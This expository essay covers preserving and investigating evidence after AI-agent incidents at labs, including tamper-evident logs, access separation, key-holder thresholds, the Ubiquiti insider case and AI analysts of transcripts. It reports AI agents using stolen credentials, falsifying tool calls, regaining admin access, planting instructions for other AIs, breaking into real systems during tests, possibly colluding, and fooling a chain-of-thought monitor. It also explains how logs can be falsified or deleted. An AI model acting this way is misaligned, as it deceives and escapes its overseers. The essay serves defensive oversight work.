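That price is a weak reason for a lab not to publish its roots, but the blockchain may be unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, and that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. That is reasonable if the suspect is a storage engineer and somebody else controls the locked account, but the hash chain is not enough if the lab's leadership is under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that a log inside the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but outsiders must still trust the operator.

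The design also encrypts the content of each action under its own key, so an auditor who needs three actions out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. It leaves out the model's chain of thought, partly to protect privacy and intellectual property. A lab investigating its own model would want that text, and could put a hash of it in the log and keep the text in restricted storage.

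### A2A-ForensicTrace

When agents work together, the evidence may be spread over several companies' systems, and an investigator may have no live access to any of them. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that lets independent agents find one another, hand over tasks and return results. Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, present a prototype that packages the evidence from such an exchange so that someone can check it later, offline. It records:

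- the "agent cards", in which agents describe their abilities, that an agent considered, trusted and selected, and the network address it then used;
- each request with its response, and the ability that the other agent actually used;
- the steps by which agents passed work to one another, changes in a task's status, and signs of overload;
- web addresses that an agent received, whether it opened them, and what came back;
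- files that an agent received, and whether software cleaned them before displaying them.

The software also records the links between these items, for example that a particular card led to a particular address. It hashes every record and link, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, and signs the root together with a hash of the whole package. The checking program first verifies the signature and hashes. If they are valid and the necessary records are present, it applies six rules, including one that tests whether an agent used an ability missing from its card. It can report the evidence as consistent, anomalous or inconclusive, or reject the package.

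Alshammari and colleagues ran 240 exchanges through the protocol's official software. Half contained one of six planted problems, and the other half were matched harmless versions. The program flagged all 120 problems, identified the right record each time, and raised no false alarms. Checking a package took a median of 1.61 milliseconds. In a separate speed test, the median rose from 0.46 milliseconds for 10 hashed items to 30.85 milliseconds for 1,000.

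The speed is convincing, but the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Alshammari and colleagues wrote both the rules and the problems the rules were meant to find. They used one small language model on one laptop. Within each set of 20 similar runs, the model always produced the same action, so the experiment was closer to 12 scenarios repeated 20 times than to 240 separate cases. They also did not systematically alter packages after signing to test whether the program would detect the changes. This detection relies on standard cryptography and probably works, but an error in the code could still undermine it.

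The prototype doesn't include storage for the packages or controls on access and retention. It doesn't cover streamed responses, push notifications or repeated attempts, and it has no trusted timestamps or way to align different agents' clocks. Someone could also substitute an older, validly signed package, and an investigator would notice only by checking it against an independent record of the expected root. The protection begins at signing, so anyone who controls the recording software or the signing key can produce a false package that passes every check.

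It also covers only the channel that agents are supposed to use. A recorder attached to the A2A protocol would have captured nothing from the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

### Deleted, missing and false entries

Someone with enough access can still destroy a tamper-evident log. Schneier and Kelsey state that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires write-once media or a paper printout. A suspect might also rather be caught deleting a log than let investigators read it. The broken chain would show that entries are gone, but not what they contained or who removed them, and a failing disk can also break a chain.

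The hashes can authenticate a copy of the lost entries found elsewhere, even on a suspect's laptop, though they cannot restore the entries themselves. The hashes for a log of a million entries take up about 34 MB, and a custodian who keeps them can check any surviving fragment without having stored the log.

Events that nobody logged are a harder problem. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves under a formal model that a log's integrity cannot establish its completeness. For example, if an agent sends eleven emails and its software logs ten, the log can be identical to that of an agent that sent only ten, with the same valid hashes and signatures. Investigators can tell the two apart only with a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of a mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through.

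Zhao gives a worked example, with invented records, of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one for it. This email disproves the firm's claim, provided that the approval server's log is complete. If part of that log is missing, the right verdict on the email is "undecidable", no matter how well the agent's own log is sealed.

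Entries that were false from the start also pass a hash-chain check, as the falsified July transcripts would have. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding assistant, and making the software record false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out something the model had written, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

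Records can be incomplete even when nobody intends it. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The tool calls in those replies never ran, but an investigator asking what the model had tried to do would not have found them. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

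Their remedy was to keep a second log, outside the agent software, of everything that passed between the software and the model and of the programs the software ran. They then compared the two logs. An item found only in the outside log suggested an omission, and an item found only in the agent's record suggested a fabrication. They fixed the rules before the runs, and the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. This result supports keeping two records much more strongly than it supports sealing one more tightly.

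An administrator who controls both logs could still make them match before sealing either, and every hash, proof and witness signature would then be valid.

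## Separating access to systems from access to evidence

Access rights determine whether a suspect can edit both of two logs. In many companies, the same few administrators run the servers, the logging and the backups, so one dishonest administrator, or one agent with an administrator's credentials, can take an action and then alter or delete the record of it.

### Four rules about access

**Separation of duties** divides a task so that no single person or system can both complete and conceal it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards, covers it in control AC-5. One of its examples is that staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit logs.

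**Least privilege** (AC-6) gives each user, and each program acting for a user, only the access their assigned tasks require. **Dual control** (NIST's "dual authorization") requires two authorised parties to approve an action. **Need-to-know** restricts information to people whose current work depends on it, whatever their rank.

Separation of duties and dual control are easy to confuse. Under separation of duties, one engineer runs the storage and another runs its logs. Under dual control, both must approve a single command. A lab can follow any of the four rules and still break another:

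| Arrangement | Rule that holds | Rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer's job is to run both the transcript store and its access logs, and she has no other rights | Least privilege | Separation of duties: she can delete a transcript and the log entry for the deletion |
| Different engineers run the store and the logs, but both can also read all staff email | Separation of duties | Least privilege: neither needs the email |
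| Two managers must approve any deletion, but 300 employees can read the case file | Dual control | Need-to-know: the suspect may be able to follow the investigation |
| Only the three investigators can open the case file, but any of them can delete it | Need-to-know | Dual control |

The first arrangement is probably the most dangerous because it would pass an ordinary access review. The reviewer checks whether each right fits the engineer's job description, and each one does, even though the job description itself is faulty.

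Control AC-5 is general, while AU-9 deals with logs. Its basic requirement is to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, but the optional additions are more useful in a misconduct case:

- store the logs on a physically different system from the one they describe;
- let only some of the privileged users manage logging;
- require two people to approve moving or deleting logs;
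- give selected privileged users read-only access;
- keep the logs on a different operating system, so that one software flaw is less likely to expose both.

NIST advises limiting who manages logging because privileged users who are themselves under audit may block the audit or change its records. An administrator at Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless networking equipment, did so in December 2020.

### The Ubiquiti case

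Nickolas Sharp had been a senior developer at Ubiquiti since August 2018. He administered its AWS account and had access to its code on GitHub. Prosecutors call his employer "Company-1", but The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* identifies it as Ubiquiti.

According to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, a February 2023 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Sharp repeatedly used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. For most of the theft, he hid his home internet address behind a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through its own servers. He also changed how long Ubiquiti kept its logs. According to the indictment, as quoted by Slashdot, he set certain AWS logs to expire after one day. The same office's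 *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* adds that he renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible.

Ubiquiti discovered the breach and, without knowing that Sharp was behind it, put him on the team repairing the damage. In January 2021, while working on that team, he wrote to the company as an anonymous attacker. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed "backdoor" into its systems. When Ubiquiti refused, he published some of the files.

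The FBI searched Sharp's home on 24 March 2021, and he denied everything. Days later he posed as a whistleblower from the response team, and news outlets published his false story that an unknown intruder had gained full administrator access to Ubiquiti's cloud. The share price fell by about 20% between 30 and 31 March, reducing the company's market value by more than $4 billion. Sharp also tried to get regulators in the US and abroad to investigate Ubiquiti.

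He pleaded guilty in February 2023 to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports that the judge rejected his claim that the scheme had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill".

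Most of the evidence that exposed Sharp was outside his control. An internet outage at his home interrupted the VPN's protection during the theft and revealed his real address, and a record of that address survived his changes to the logs. Investigators also traced the VPN connection to a Surfshark account bought through Sharp's PayPal account in July 2020. Sharp told the FBI that he had not used Surfshark before Ubiquiti discovered the breach. When agents confronted him with the purchase records, he said that somebody else must have used his PayPal account. The FBI also seized a laptop he had used in the theft.

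Sharp could change settings at AWS but not a payment record at PayPal. Ubiquiti was also lucky. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, the December 2021 announcement of his arrest, quotes an FBI official who credits "a simple technical glitch" with ending the scheme.

Least privilege might not have prevented the theft, because a cloud administrator needs wide access to do the job. Separation of duties would have protected the logs better. If another team had controlled how long AWS kept the logs, Sharp would have needed an accomplice or a second set of stolen credentials to change that setting. A retention lock would also have stopped him from shortening the retention period for logs already stored.

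Putting Sharp on the response team was understandable, since he knew the systems well and nobody suspected him, but it gave him a chance to learn what his colleagues had found. Ubiquiti could have avoided this by withholding the evidence from everyone whose credentials could have been used for the theft until independent records cleared them. This rule doesn't require guessing who is guilty. If Ubiquiti had trusted the names on the session files, it might have suspended innocent coworkers and kept Sharp on the team.

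### An evidence store outside the lab's control

An AI lab can keep preserved evidence in a cloud account that its ordinary administrators cannot enter. The account needs its own billing, encryption keys and sign-in system, the last of which is easy to overlook. If the account accepts the lab's usual company login, whoever runs that login can create a user called "investigator" and open the files. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents with administrator rights also gained access to credentials for the company's cloud identity service in July 2026. An evidence account that trusted this service could have been exposed too.

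A separate account is probably enough when the suspect is an engineer or an agent. When a senior executive is implicated, an outside organisation such as a forensic company should own the account, because the executive cannot order its staff to open or close it. The drawback is that another organisation then holds some of the lab's most sensitive data.

**Feeds into the store** should be able to add records and do nothing else. NIST recommends specifying which actions each person and program may take on audit records, listing reading, writing, executing, appending and deleting separately. Permission to write, unlike permission to append, often includes permission to overwrite, though a locked store keeps the original. An agent that stole a feed's credential could still add false records, but couldn't remove true ones or see what investigators had collected. The store should record each arrival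 time itself, so that a record invented later cannot pass as an old one.

The lab's systems should send records to the store. If the store fetched them instead, it would need credentials for many live systems, and anyone who broke into it could use those credentials to attack the lab.

**The evidence custodian** should have no rights on the live systems and should not report to anyone implicated in the incident. Whoever opens a case should check the custodian's reporting line all the way up to the board. A custodian in the legal department may be suitable when the suspect is a storage engineer, but not when the suspect is the chief executive and the head of legal reports to them. For such cases, the lab should name a replacement in advance, such as an outside firm that answers to a board committee. The choice of lead investigator is a separate decision.

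An access log records who opened each evidence file, when, and for which case. It can help trace a leak and can show whether investigators ever opened the files that might have cleared the suspect. Because the custodian also reads files, a separate reviewer should hold the log, and the custodian should not be able to edit it. Few people should see the log, because the files investigators open reveal what they suspect.

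**Emergency access** is for when the custodian cannot respond in time. Suppose that at 03:00 an agent is using stolen credentials, and responders need its preserved transcript to find out which ones it took. Two authorised key holders approve the request, and a responder can read the files from that run for four hours before access ends automatically. The system notifies the custodian and the reviewer. NIST describes a similar "audited override" for situations such as a threat to human life. Emergency access should cover reading only, because it is hard to think of an emergency in which deleting the preserved copy would help.

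The table shows one way to divide rights. "Delete" includes shortening a retention period or destroying an encryption key, where the lock allows it.

| Role | Live systems | Add evidence | Read evidence | Delete evidence | Grant access to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform engineers | Full rights over their own systems | Only through the feeds | No | No | No |
| AI agents at work | Rights for the current task | Only through the feeds | No | No | No |
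| Logging feed | Reads the logs it sends | Yes | No | No | No |
| On-call responders | Pause, isolate, take snapshots | Yes | Only with emergency approval | No | No |
| Evidence custodian | None | Yes | Yes, and the system logs each reading | Only with the key holders' approval | Yes, for a named case |
| Investigators | None | Their own notes and results | Files for their case | No | No |
| Key holders | Whatever their usual job requires | No | No | Approve jointly, but cannot carry it out | Approve emergency access jointly |
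| Access reviewer | None | No | Only the log of reading | No | No |
| Senior executives | None | No | Only what the lead investigator releases | No | No |

Permissions tend to grow over time, so the lab should test whether its systems still enforce the table. Twice a year, someone in each role could use a dummy file to try an action the table forbids, and the access reviewer could check that the attempt failed and set off an alert.

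### How many key holders

If one key holder can approve a deletion alone, a suspect needs to persuade only one person. But requiring two holders to both approve means a single absence can block urgent work. Labs can balance these risks with a rule such as two-of-three, which lets any two of three holders act.

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, through bribery, pressure, deception or a stolen credential, and that the chances are independent. The figure is only illustrative. The probability that enough holders are compromised to act is then:

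Two of three: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%

Three of five: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.12%

The first line covers the three possible pairs of compromised holders, each with one honest colleague, and its last term covers the case in which all three are compromised. The second line does the same for three, four and five compromised holders.

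The next table adds two other risks. It assumes that each holder also has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable when responders call.

| Rule | Enough holders compromised to act | Too few holders reachable | At least one holder compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% | 9.8% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% | 23% |

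A three-of-five scheme is better than a two-of-three scheme at preventing abuse and keeping emergency access available, but it gives more people a chance to leak. One compromised holder cannot open the store alone but can warn the suspect about a request to open it. Requests to the holders should therefore state the action and a case number, and leave out the suspect's name where possible.

All of these figures assume that the holders are independent, which may not be true if they share a manager. Suppose two of three holders report to the same manager, who also has a 5% chance of being compromised and can pressure both into approving. The chance of abuse rises from 0.73% to about 5.7% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725), which is worse than relying on a single holder with no such manager. Under three-of-five, a manager who supervises two holders still needs one more approval, and the chance of abuse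 is about 0.82%. If the manager supervises three of the five, it rises to about 5.1%. So no manager should supervise enough holders to meet the threshold.

Copies of one AI model are an even worse choice. They share the same training, so a misleading request that persuades one copy will often persuade the others. If the copies always fail together, the chance of abuse is 5% under either two-of-three or three-of-five. Real copies don't behave identically because their outputs are partly random, but this randomness means an agent may get approval by submitting many requests. If each copy wrongly approves 5% of requests, independently each time, the chance that at least two of three approve is 0.73% for a single request, but an agent that can submit 100 requests has about a 52% chance of getting one through.

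A lab should therefore count all copies of a model as one holder, limit repeated requests and alert the custodian to refusals. Models from the same family as the suspect model should have no vote. For human holders, NIST suggests rotating dual-control duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

### AI agents as account holders

An AI agent that can log in to a system needs the same restrictions as a person with the same access. Each agent should have its own identity, credentials that expire when its task ends, and no more rights than the person it works for. Otherwise, a junior researcher could ask an agent to do something the lab does not allow the researcher to do. An agent that uses an engineer's login also turns it into a shared account, and NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability.

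Agents that act through engineers' logins can also defeat dual control. Suppose one engineer's agent requests the deletion of old files, and a second engineer's agent approves it while clearing her queue. The log shows approvals from two accounts, although no human looked at the request. Important approvals should therefore require a physical act that an agent cannot perform, such as touching a hardware security key.

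Agents that maintain logging code are a harder case because they can affect the evidence without any access to the logs. For example, an agent that maintains the program that writes transcripts might propose speeding it up by leaving out any tool result longer than 50 KB. The change may be an honest attempt to save storage, but if an agent later copied large files, much of the evidence would be missing from the transcripts.

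Least privilege can hold in this example while separation of duties fails, since the same model does the work and influences how the lab records it. Restricting access to the store won't help. The lab has to control changes to the code:

- A person outside the team that uses the agent approves each change. A different model can help with the review, but a copy of the same one adds little.
- The custodian keeps a hash of the approved version and checks that it is the version in use.
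- After each change, someone carries out a set of known actions, such as 50 tool calls with results of different lengths, and the custodian checks that all 50 arrive complete. These actions should look like ordinary work, or the code could treat them differently.

If investigators later suspect that model of misconduct, they should also treat its past changes to the logging code as evidence. The code history will show when each change took effect, and so which transcripts that change may have shortened.

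### Removing a suspect's access

If a lab cuts off a suspect's access before copying the evidence, the suspect may destroy whatever they can still reach or warn an accomplice, but waiting too long lets the misconduct continue. NIST recommends disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals within a set time after discovering the risk, with close coordination between system administrators, lawyers, human resources and the officials in charge. Each additional person may accidentally reveal information, so the group should be as small as the work allows.

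The case of two brothers at a US government contractor illustrates the danger of cutting off access incompletely. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases of government information on 18 February 2025, the day he and his brother Sohaib lost their jobs. Prosecutors say that about a minute after deleting one of them, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The technology site devtake reports that the company disabled Sohaib's credentials during the firing but left Muneeb's active, and that the deletions followed between 16:55 and 17:51. Prosecutors also say that someone wiped the brothers' company laptops before the laptops were returned.

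When nobody is in immediate danger, the following order reduces both risks:

1. **Copy what the suspect could destroy.** The custodian uses the existing feeds and takes snapshots from outside the suspect's systems, so nobody has to ask the suspect's team for help. The people involved discuss the case only in channels that the suspect does not administer.
2. **Remove the power to delete.** The lab can lengthen and lock retention periods for all logs of a given kind, which doesn't single anyone out, and set an alert for attempts to change them.
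3. **Decide whether to watch.** NIST lists suspicion of a specific person as a reason to record their sessions, in consultation with lawyers. Door records can help establish whether the person was in the building when their account acted. The lab should set an end date and agree on events that end the watching at once, such as an attempt to copy data out.
4. **List every route in.** These include accounts, open sessions, access keys, door badges, shared passwords, and any agents or scheduled jobs that run under the suspect's name. A scheduled job could be a deadman switch set off when its owner stops logging in, so someone should copy and pause these jobs.
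5. **Cut everything at the same time.** A good moment is at the start of a meeting, when the suspect is away from the keyboard and a colleague can collect the laptop. NIST notes that removing a right may not take effect until the user next opens a file, so administrators should also end all open sessions. A second person then works through the list and confirms that each route is closed.
6. **Disable accounts without deleting them.** Someone should also switch off the routines that normally erase a departing employee's mailbox or wipe a returned laptop.

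Closing accounts doesn't stop a suspect from influencing witnesses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) also charges Sohaib Akhter with witness tampering. Investigators may therefore need to interview important witnesses on the day the accounts are closed, before the suspect can contact them.

Responders can pause an AI agent without holding a meeting first. They should pause it before revoking its credentials, because a running agent may react when a login stops working. They also need to pause other agents that share the same credentials or messages, and replace any keys that could create new accounts. Removing accounts alone would not have been enough in the case Axios reports, where an OpenAI model used leftover key material to regain administrator access on 19 July.

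### Urgent work and the people who know the system

Under the design above, separating access mainly delays the investigation rather than the urgent response that engineers may worry about. One responder can pause an agent, isolate a machine or take a snapshot without asking anyone. A second approval is needed only to delete evidence, read it in an emergency or change who controls it. The design gives responders more freedom than NIST's exception, which drops the requirement for dual control over logs when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response.

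Preserving evidence and restricting access to it can still slow recovery. Engineers have to wait for copies before they rebuild a system, and responders who cannot look freely through old transcripts may take longer to find the cause of an outage. If responders often need emergency access for ordinary repairs, the lab should give them a separate, short-term copy of the operational logs instead of loosening the rules for the evidence store.

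A stronger objection is that investigators need the team's expertise. The engineer who built a storage system may be the only person who can explain a strange entry in its log, and a rule that excludes everyone with the relevant access rights could exclude the whole team. But investigators can use an expert's knowledge without giving the expert control of the evidence. An investigator can open a working copy on a shared screen and control the keyboard while the engineer explains what it means. The engineer should see only the files needed for the question, since the full case file would reveal what investigators already know.

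Investigators can also test the engineer's explanation by asking, before they open a second log, what it should contain if the explanation is right. An engineer who says that a routine backup caused the deletions should be able to predict roughly when the backup server started and which files it read. A guilty expert might still give a prediction that fits, especially if they prepared the records in advance, so investigators should ask the same question of someone who did not run the system. If Ubiquiti had consulted Sharp this way, he could still have misled his colleagues about the logs, but he would have had less chance to see what else they had found.

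A lab with five infrastructure engineers cannot divide every duty among them, but it can give an outside custodian control of the locked logs. This would protect against the kind of log changes that Sharp made and take little of the engineers' time. Requiring two approvals for every routine change would be a mistake in a lab of any size, because people who approve 40 requests a day soon stop reading them, and a suspect could hide a harmful request among the rest.

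## Using AI models to examine the evidence

An evidence custodian may hand over an intact archive that is far too large for people to read. The transcripts in the July incident were often many millions of tokens long. Even at two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript. At that length, the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR received would take a full-time reader about 65 years, but three investigators had six days on site.

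The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits free. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle for the model to process 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each in under seven minutes.

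Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst meant that the model was examining an attack in which other copies of it had taken part. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack and produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last batch. A fresh copy of a model doesn't remember what other copies did, so it has no actions of its own to hide, but it shares their tendencies. METR pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds, and that reading about this might make it more inclined to collude again. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have, and it could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately misled the investigators.

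The filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks also interfered with using it to read the records of an attack, until OpenAI provided access without them. A lab should arrange such access in advance.

### Errors in METR's analysis

METR's main method was the sweep, in which GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that showed a particular behaviour, such as trying to delete messages, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. METR ran twelve sweeps over the full set. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the sweeps.

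Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

The most serious miss involved the falsified tool calls. An early sweep for deception missed them, and METR found them only in follow-up work. Even the later sweep for tampering, which led to the 96 transcripts, did not detect falsification by the agent that had founded the main message board.

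METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that such an investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. Both judgments are convincing, so investigators need a way to catch an AI analyst's mistakes.

### Adopting the suspect's view

GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the outlook of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR found no specific evidence that either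 analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception.

People can also rely too heavily on what a model says about its own beliefs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that the company's models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had said in their chain of thought that the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based solely on what the model said.

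An experiment on one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, helped change Anthropic's view. The company showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads the chain of thought and found that it would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated.

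Investigators could guard against this by having one analyst judge the actions and tool results without the chain of thought, while another reads everything. If the two disagree, a person should read the transcript. Discarding the chain of thought would be a mistake, because it can contain the clearest evidence of intent.

Evidence can also contain text meant to influence an AI reader. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes an agent that tried to plant malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and carry them out. An AI model analyzing the evidence might obey such text, so it should work on copies, without internet access or permission to change any evidence.

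### The retrospective searches of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. The table compares that search with the ones that followed.

| Search | What prompted it | Amount searched | What it found | How long the conduct had gone unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents in six runs | Three to four months for the earliest, from April |
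| AISI, from 28 July | A security alert about outgoing data | 122 test runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | Up to three days |
| Anthropic, August | Assembling transcripts for METR | A set the July search had missed | One incident | About seven months, since January |
| Anthropic, by 9 September | The January incident | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents and nothing else as severe | Not applicable |

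AISI found its incident quickly because its security team was watching network traffic, a record separate from the agents' transcripts. Anthropic had the evidence in its own transcripts for months without noticing it. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations identified in its July search, and the two it reached had not detected the intrusions.

The July search missed the January incident because of how Anthropic selected the files. It used AI agents to identify transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and the agents missed a set. Reading the selected files more accurately would not have revealed the incident. Preparing the records for an outside investigator exposed the gap before METR's review began.

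The wider search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed those. Claude never read the other 98%, so the search would have missed any incident that left no such sign. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could run a search of this size.

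What counts as a finding also depends on the severity threshold. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but a finding of nothing "as severe" does not rule out conduct that the affected organisations would want to know about.

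All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside company, Irregular. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs in July work out to about 1 in 23,500. Irregular says that ordinary monitoring tools work poorly on these logs because they flag the attacks a model is supposed to carry out as well as those it is not. It also says that several customers' later disclosures concern the same underlying fault, so they should not count as separate discoveries.

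OpenAI's own search is harder to assess. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the company was investigating further cases of agents escaping containment. The Next Web later reported that researchers claimed OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites.

### Checks on an AI analyst

Investigators should use at least one model from a developer not implicated in the incident. Copies of the suspect model count as one reviewer, just as they count as one key holder, and METR's two reviews of the malicious submission illustrate why. Sending a lab's transcripts to a competitor's servers would expose the lab's secrets, so the evidence custodian could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. Such a model may be worse at analyzing the transcripts, and it may still miss some of the same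 things as the suspect model because developers train their models on much of the same text.

Duplicate review works best when neither reader sees the other's verdict. It also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both readers missed. Suppose people have confirmed 80 falsified transcripts found by one reader and 70 found by another, with 60 on both lists. The second reader found 60 of the first reader's 80, or 75%, which suggests that its 70 are about 75% of the total. The total would then be about 93. The readers found 90 between them, so both missed about three. This estimate is reliable only if the two readers' misses are unrelated. If both overlook the subtlest cases, the real number is higher.

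A second organisation can provide a similar check. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate examinations of AISI's incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's first report give the same count for Mythos 5, nine of its 43 runs. AISI had run the tests itself, so both it and the model's developer had the transcripts.

A custodian can measure how much an AI analyst misses by planting test records. The custodian could add 50 invented transcripts with falsified entries to a working copy and keep the list of planted transcripts secret. If the analyst finds 45, its catch rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. The planted falsifications have to be as subtle as real falsifications might be, and the planted records must never enter the preserved originals.

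Anthropic's wider search included an informal test of this kind, since it found the four known incidents again. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), and Anthropic knew about those incidents when it designed the search. METR checked its estimated times against 20 exact times that it asked OpenAI to retrieve. The ten estimates taken from clocks were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten calculated ones to within a few minutes.

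People should also read random samples, including material that the analyst dismissed. This helps find common errors but can easily miss rare incidents. If people read 300 random transcripts from the roughly 472 million that Anthropic's first stage discarded and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contained one. But up to about 4.7 million transcripts could still contain incidents. Planted records are more informative at this scale.

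Investigators need to save every prompt and output automatically, along with the model version, the settings and a hash of each input. METR acknowledges that it no longer remembers some of the sweeps it ran on its first visit. It also had no chance to check what context the model had received for one late classification of messages. Without such details, a critic cannot tell whether a surprising result came from the evidence or from the wording of a prompt.

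### What 100 traced messages can establish

METR's best check on completeness was its random sample of 100 board messages, excluding files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that posted each message. It found the exact action for 93, identified only the likely author for six, and found no author for one.

A sample gives only a range for the share of messages on the whole board that have no author in the transcripts. If that share were *p*, the chance of 100 random messages all having an author there would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. So even if all 100 sampled messages had authors in the transcripts, about 3% of all messages could still have come from agents missing from the dataset.

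When there is at least one failure, the usual range has a lower and an upper end. For five failures, the lower end is the rate at which five or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would be equally rare. The rows for zero and five failures are illustrations, and the other two rows apply the same method to METR's results.

| Failures in 100 | Meaning | 95% range for all messages |
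|---|---|---|
| 0 | Illustration | Up to about 3% |
| 1 | METR found no author | About 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 | Illustration | About 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 7 | METR did not find the exact action | About 2.9% to 13.9% |

METR states that agents in its dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This fits its best estimate of 99%, but the sample alone does not quite rule out a figure just under 95%. METR also estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, which could be several points too high or too low.

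These ranges account for sampling error but assume that the search itself made no mistakes. METR's earlier test showed that such mistakes can be large. Its analyst traced three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to their authors in the roughly 285 transcripts then available. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more closely and traced six. OpenAI also repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. The larger sample narrowed the range to about 20% to 30%, but this range still doesn't account for authors that the search missed.

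Investigators cannot use a sample of surviving messages to determine how many messages agents deleted before OpenAI copied the board. Deleted messages would not be in the sample, so the result would be the same whether agents had deleted ten or ten thousand.

It could help to trace in the opposite direction, by picking 100 random posts that the transcripts show as successful and looking for each one on the board. If all 100 were there, investigators could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such posts had disappeared, although 3% of 70,000 is still 2,100 messages. The test would also miss any deleted message whose author's transcript was missing or had lost that part of the run.

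## Who leads the investigation and on what terms

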